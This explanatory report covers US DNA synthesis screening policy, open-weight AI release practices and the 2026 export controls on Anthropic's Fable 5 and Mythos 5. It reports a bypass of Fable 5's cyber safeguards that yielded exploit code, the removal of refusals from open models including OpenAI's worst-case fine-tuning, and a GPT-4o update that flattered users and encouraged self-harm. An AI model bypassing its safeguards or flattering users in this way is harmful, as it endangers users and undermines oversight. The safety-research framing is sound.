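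Suppliers don't have to build all of this themselves. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offers free software that compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so that neither the customer's design nor the list of dangerous sequences leaks. Another free tool, the Common Mechanism, is open source. But suppliers have not all used the same definition of a dangerous sequence. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that when companies draw up their own lists, a customer can try several companies, hoping that one won't flag the order.

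### From guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because officials could update it more easily than a law. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the guidance in October 2010.

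A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers were complying. It still made a case for requiring federal grantees and contractors to use compliant suppliers as a condition of funding. These buyers purchased so much of the DNA sold in the United States that the rule would give companies a strong reason to screen.

HHS replaced its guidance in 2023, extending it to RNA, much shorter sequences and benchtop synthesizers. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, confirms that following it was voluntary. In the month the new guidance came out, President Biden ordered a screening requirement tied to federal funding. The White House published the resulting framework in 2024, which let suppliers certify their own compliance. Biden had also told two departments to develop standards and stress tests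 for screening, but neither had produced them when President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025.

The framework survived a little longer. Its first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which withdrew the framework and gave officials 90 days to replace it, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and his co-authors heard from researchers who disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

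| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding, with penalties |
| Shortest sequence to screen, in nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) | 200 | 50 | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 |
| Minimum time to keep records | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | 3 years | 8 years |
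| Benchtop synthesizers | Not covered | Vet buyers, track use | Vet buyers, track use | Machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Who checks the screening | Nobody | Nobody | Suppliers certify themselves | A federal agency tests it |

### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

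To be eligible, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern, so companies will no longer each decide what counts as dangerous. A supplier's assurance that it complies will no longer be enough, because NIST will also send test orders designed to find weaknesses.

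The penalties fall on the buyers. A scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole university. The False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, also applies to compliance. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had no comparable penalties.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Many community labs are also outside the policy because they rely on membership fees and donations. Their orders may still be screened if they use a supplier that screens everyone, but they don't have to choose such a supplier, and suppliers don't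 have to screen their orders.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports *Science*'s interviews with three American experts, who all supported screening but saw weaknesses in the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought some key terms were vague and the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

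A later president can also rewrite the policy without asking Congress, as Trump did with Biden's.

### Synthesizers that refuse a job

A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. No company then sees the sequences it makes unless the synthesizer's manufacturer has built in a check.

Earlier rules focused on who could buy DNA synthesizers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary of the 2024 framework, manufacturers had to confirm that both the buyer and the buyer's institution were legitimate, and to track machines that changed hands. They also had to restrict sales of any chemicals that only their machines use. This gives a manufacturer some influence after the sale, because a synthesizer is useless without supplies. Makers of 3D printers have less of this influence, because owners can buy plastic almost anywhere.

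NSTM-6 requires DNA synthesisers to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, much as New York and California want 3D printers to block gun parts. Laboratories can use a synthesiser offline only in limited circumstances and under conditions that NIST has verified. Screening is easier for DNA than for 3D printing because the software compares a string of letters with known dangerous sequences, rather than inferring what a tube or a bracket is for.

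The rule applies to new machines. Gronvall noted that the many synthesizers already in laboratories remain open to misuse, and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, write that securing these machines is necessary to their strategy, but that as far as they can tell nobody works on it full-time.

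### How well screening has worked in tests

In May 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported on orders they had placed with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six were willing to provide DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies had known the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. That is a reasonable objection to any claim that a stranger could have bought the same material, because suppliers are supposed to treat a well-known university differently from an unknown buyer. But the consortium could speak only for its own members, and most of the companies in the test were not members. Esvelt founded the organisation behind SecureDNA, so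 he has an interest in showing that suppliers need better tools.

Interviews with 18 companies, which Kane and Parker published the same year, support a less dramatic conclusion. The companies said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But their methods and the sensitivity of their software varied, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

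AI has made screening harder because screening tools look for resemblance to known threats, and AI models can now design proteins that differ from anything in nature. In October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and the DNA suppliers IDT and Twist Bioscience reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past some screening tools. The team also helped develop a fix, and in a second round of testing the updated software flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders, according to Epstein and colleagues.

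Microsoft's chief scientific officer later tested four of the updated tools on shorter pieces of DNA. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and that upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considered it urgent to develop approaches that do not depend on comparing sequences, because AI design tools will keep improving.

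These results concern software, and a supplier benefits only if it installs the update. The researchers worked with the toolmakers and shared what they found, which is close to the coordinated disclosure that cryptographers practise. This led to a repair before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness. It depended on finding companies that were already screening and wanted to do it better.

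### The coverage sum

Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that the industry just reaches the first target, and that the second describes the companies that screen. A dangerous order sent to a supplier chosen at random would then be caught with a probability of

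0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

So screening would stop 72 percent of such orders and miss the other 28 percent. The missed orders would be the 20 percent sent to suppliers which don't screen and the 8 percent sent to suppliers which screen but fail to recognise the sequence.

A buyer who wants to cause harm and knows which companies don't screen will order from one of them, and the order will go undetected however good the other companies' software is.

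| Suppliers that screen | Of those, share that detect | Caught if the buyer chooses at random | Caught if the buyer knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Better software slightly improves the third column but doesn't affect the fourth, which changes only when the last supplier starts to screen. The calculation treats all suppliers as equally large and equally easy to buy from. If all the big companies screen, they will check far more than 80 percent of ordinary orders, but that won't stop a buyer who looks for a small company that doesn't screen.

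This is why Sentinel Bio also wants what it calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that a bad actor should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. NSTM-6 makes that harder because federally funded scientists need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who can see the list of certified suppliers can also see which companies are missing. A missing company may still screen orders, but the list gives a bad actor fewer suppliers to try.

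Reporting can make up for some of the gap. Suppose a buyer tries three suppliers at random and each independently has a 72 percent chance of catching the order. The chance that at least one order gets through is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier flags the buyer is 1 − 0.28³, or about 98 percent. A buyer who is only refused can try elsewhere, but if the supplier also tells the FBI, investigators have a chance to act before the buyer can use the DNA. Under NSTM-6, the verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so reporting no longer depends only on a supplier's willingness to report its own customer.

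The world is probably well short of the 80 percent target. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports public evidence of screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it.

### Why responsible suppliers asked for a law

Screening costs money, and the customer gets nothing for it. The software is cheap or free, but experts have to review flagged orders and follow up with customers. As the price of making DNA has fallen, the experts' salaries have taken up a larger share of what a supplier earns. If screening costs a hypothetical average of $5 an order, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $500 order and 10 percent to the cost of a $50 order. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less or keep the difference.

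Voluntary screening therefore puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage to those that don't. According to NTI, the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards. The new policy helps these firms with federally funded customers, but a company that sells only to private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

A law covering every supplier would remove the price advantage, and several companies have asked for one. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills to require screening. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise, asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates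 and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories.

The companies' support is partly self-interested. A standard protocol protects a supplier from liability if a customer misuses its product. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, favour a mandate but warn that it could also entrench the largest suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. They think clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce this risk, because small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own systems.

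Some scientists doubt that the law is needed. Epstein and his co-authors describe the view that screening requirements are largely for show, because universities already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That argument is strongest for federally funded universities, the buyers NSTM-6 already covers, and weakest for a private company or an individual with no institution to supervise them.

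Industry has not supported every proposal. In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council opposed a state bill to certify DNA suppliers, partly because it wanted federal rules rather than different rules in each state. The bill's sponsors withdrew it. A 2022 California law only required the state university system to write guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

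Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who buy sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would list those sequences. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the bill also provides for audits and for tests in which people try to get past the screening.

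The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had passed when NTI reviewed them in mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

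Under Britain's voluntary guidance of October 2024, suppliers should verify every customer, have customers update their details every 18 months, and keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. The government has no means of enforcing the guidance comparable to the American threat of lost funding.

The European Union plans to go further than either country. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, whoever its customers are. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand's government also proposed a mandate, but the bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

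China has no national screening policy, though some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders. Foreign suppliers also have a commercial reason to meet American rules. Buyers in the United States make an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and under NSTM-6 any supplier, foreign or domestic, needs certification to sell to federally funded buyers.

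## Release rules set by AI developers and model-hosting sites

A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, but a company that publishes a model's weights never sees what its users do with them. Its rules therefore have to apply before release or on the sites where people download models.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. Downloads soon exceeded 3 million a month, and OpenAI couldn't recall those copies even if it stopped offering the model.

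*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists controls that stop working once people run a model themselves, including access controls, rate limits and monitoring. Users can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Some oversight can continue after a model is openly released. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run one for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that these companies know which models they are running, and that developers could work with them to monitor misuse. This monitoring wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

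### How far open models trail closed ones

Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it promoted as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

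*Open Technical Problems* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months, but it relies on studies from 2024 and 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts the gap at less than a year.

### Licences that ban certain uses

Some developers release their models under licences that forbid particular uses. Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Clear cases of developers successfully enforcing these bans against people who downloaded the weights are hard to find.

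To enforce a licence, a developer first has to learn of the breach, which may happen on a private computer in another country. It may also have to prove that an altered model came from its own. Researchers can fairly easily test whether two models are related, but *Open Technical Problems* estimates that tracing every model on a large hosting site would take millions of comparisons. A licence is therefore more likely to restrain a company with customers and a reputation than a criminal.

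Restricting who may download a model has similar problems. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to copy.

### OpenAI's test of a deliberately worsened model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how company researchers made private versions that no longer refused harmful requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

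OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two main questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's danger threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

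OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worsened model stayed below the threshold. On one of four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model also below the threshold. It scored lower than o3 on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, ran further tests. The worsened model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could search the web.

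Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. They had trained gpt-oss to be more dangerous but had not done the same to rival models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those. This would overstate gpt-oss's contribution, which errs on the side of caution. But the tests measured answers to questions, not success in a laboratory, and OpenAI made the final decision about its own product.

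Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems*, Casper and colleagues examined the technical documents for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation.

| Safeguard | Model families, out of ten, whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Tests on a version that someone has tampered with | 1 (gpt-oss) |
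| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and altered versions | 0 |

The table lists only the precautions that developers have disclosed, and they may have taken others. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

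European law may give developers more reason to test. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models it classes as posing "systemic risk", and a voluntary code explains how to meet those duties. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from most of the Act's duties unless they fall into that class. De Gregorio argues that the exemption is unclear about models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. A strict reading would place heavy duties on many open-weight developers, while a loose one could leave some risky models without scrutiny.

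### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Developers use safety training to make a model withhold dangerous information it has learned. They also filter training data to try to keep the model from learning such information, which leaves less for a later user to recover.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. It made little difference. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

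O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For comparison, they trained one of these models on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms common in sensitive biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, passed without further checks.

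The strictest filter removed every document the search flagged, about 8 percent of the main training text and 9 percent of the text used in a final stage. In another version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only about 5 percent of that stage's text. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

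The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after the original training.

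Filtering is the most promising technical safeguard for open weights so far, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone included in the prompt. None of the defences in the experiment withstood every combination of attacks. The models were small, and larger ones may need more extensive filtering. The questions tested knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

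Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A general-purpose model doesn't need most specialised virology, although leaving it out would make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher. In cybersecurity, much of the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner protect it, so a filter could make the model less useful for defence as well as attack.

### Staged release since GPT-2

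The best-known example of staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

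The delay in releasing the full-sized GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. It couldn't have lasted much longer, because two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. Critics said that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The lack of misuse could mean that the critics were right or that the precautions helped, and it isn't known what would have happened if OpenAI had released every version at once.

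A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, study how people misuse it and publish the weights later. *Open Technical Problems* also discusses releasing part of a model and keeping the rest on the developer's servers. The developer would keep some control during a trial period, but splitting the model slows it down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part.

### Hugging Face and models that never refuse

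Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models, and listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. It has content rules and can restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that such sites struggle to find and remove every model that breaks their rules. Users may upload thousands of new models in a day, and a model's description might not reveal what it can do.

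Models with their refusals removed are easy to find there. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Including other techniques would raise the total. These counts don't show how many people use the models, and several listings may be versions of the same model.

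The owner of a hosting site would have to decide whether removing a model's refusals is itself misuse. Security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks, and police can use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Other people want a model that doesn't lecture them. Michigan Public reported that a user in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Hugging Face can't tell these users apart when they download the same file.

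A general ban on models with their refusals removed would probably deter casual users but not committed ones, much as Thingiverse's ban on gun files did. The developer of one tool for removing refusals was already working to keep it available in case hosting sites took these models down. He objected to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

### What is known about misuse

The clearest harm so far involves sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from the use of open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long been able to do this with image-editing software, but the new models made it much easier for those without special skills. *Open Technical Problems* reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

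The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and harder to interpret. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and continuously. The NCSC blamed the rise on this software being available alongside "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

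The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had observed. It did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access to closed ones. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to the resellers, but the number can't be estimated from the report.

It also describes the attacks of one autumn. On 1 December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Once open models reach that level, the reassurance that AI adds nothing new may no longer be true.

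In biology, the best evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks resembling parts of the process for making a virus.

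Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI gave no significant benefit. It may have helped modestly in other ways. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

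So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

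The trial tested closed models, but its results are still relevant to open ones. If open models trail closed ones by no more than a year, those available to download in December 2026 should be at least as capable as the closed models of late 2025, which were newer than most of those in the trial. The results therefore can't show that current open models are safe in the hands of novices, and they can't show that the models are unsafe either. The trial also didn't examine what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

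### How to measure marginal risk

People who disagree about open models often make different comparisons. One points out that a model will answer a dangerous question, and another replies that the answer is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps to work out what an open model adds. The table applies these steps to the cyberattacks the NCSC described.

| Step | Question | AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2026 |
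|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI agents to break into poorly protected systems |
| Existing risk | What would happen without open models? | Attackers would exploit the same weaknesses, often more slowly |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Good security practice, where organisations follow it |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Cheaper and more persistent attacks, though some attackers could buy access to closed models |
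| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Current attacks are easy to detect, but defenders have been slower to use AI |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | Attackers may become stealthier, and nobody has published a count by type of model |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the danger, though they could still be right about the danger itself. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software weaknesses to be low. At the time they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, so the NCSC's report is a reason to revisit that judgement.

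The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The case for openness and the argument about future models

Scientists can examine an open model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same version, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company.

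Open weights also spare smaller companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing time to train at early-2024 prices. People who use open models depend less on a few firms for access and can decide for themselves what a model should refuse. But open weights don't reduce chipmakers' market power, and some research also needs the training data, which developers often keep private.

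Defenders can use open models too, though they may benefit less than attackers. An earlier NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 judged that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both cyber defence and attack. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Attackers can let an agent fail repeatedly, which a hospital can't allow on its live systems.

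Özcan and colleagues accept many of these benefits but object to judging each release mainly against existing models, because that standard changes with every release. Suppose each new model raises some risk by 5 percent, and its developer compares it only with the previous one. After ten releases the risk would be 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release had raised it by more than 5 percent. People can also improve a model after its release with techniques that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

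A fixed limit avoids the first problem, because the answer to OpenAI's question about the "High" threshold would have been the same however many dangerous models its rivals had released. But a developer that withholds a model to respect such a limit loses the benefits of release, and may prevent little harm if a competitor publishes a similar model a month later. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, access only for verified users. They argue against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because by then nobody could withdraw the model that caused it.

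Open models lag the strongest closed models by a few months, which offers some protection. Companies can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can download anything comparable. The lag helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine or closing the gaps in DNA screening usually takes longer than fixing a program.

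## Export controls applied to AI models and chips

American AI developers don't need the government's permission to publish a model's weights. The government came closest to requiring it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some weights to its export control list but excluded published ones.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

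BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) covered advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights. The package, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required developers to get a licence before sending many countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that open-weight models were exempt because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Oddly, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them.

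In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. When officials wanted to restrict a particular model in June 2026, they therefore had no working rule about AI models and used a more general power. BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

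### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two closed versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on the evening of 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, used either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,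 so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that new releases of the most advanced models would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

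The government's supporters described the bypass as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the government reportedly planned no similar order for comparable models.

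Anthropic later tested how much risk Fable 5 added beyond that of other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular capability from attackers.

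Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, letting listed trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

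Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it interrupted more ordinary coding work. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, it might be able to limit the effect of a future order to foreigners, but it would have to ask its users for more personal information.

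### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials often use these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

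The letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in California, the law treats that as an export to Canada. Citizens and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an unusual basis for excluding a Canadian.

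Even if the models were controlled technology, using one over the internet may not be an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

| Target of the control | Who would be affected | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Smallest, since the weights are the technology itself |
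| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain controlled technical information from the model | Officials must link the answers to items already under control |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter named the models themselves and was broad enough to stop all foreign use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the law. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover source code from it. BIS had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security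 Act to bring such use under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

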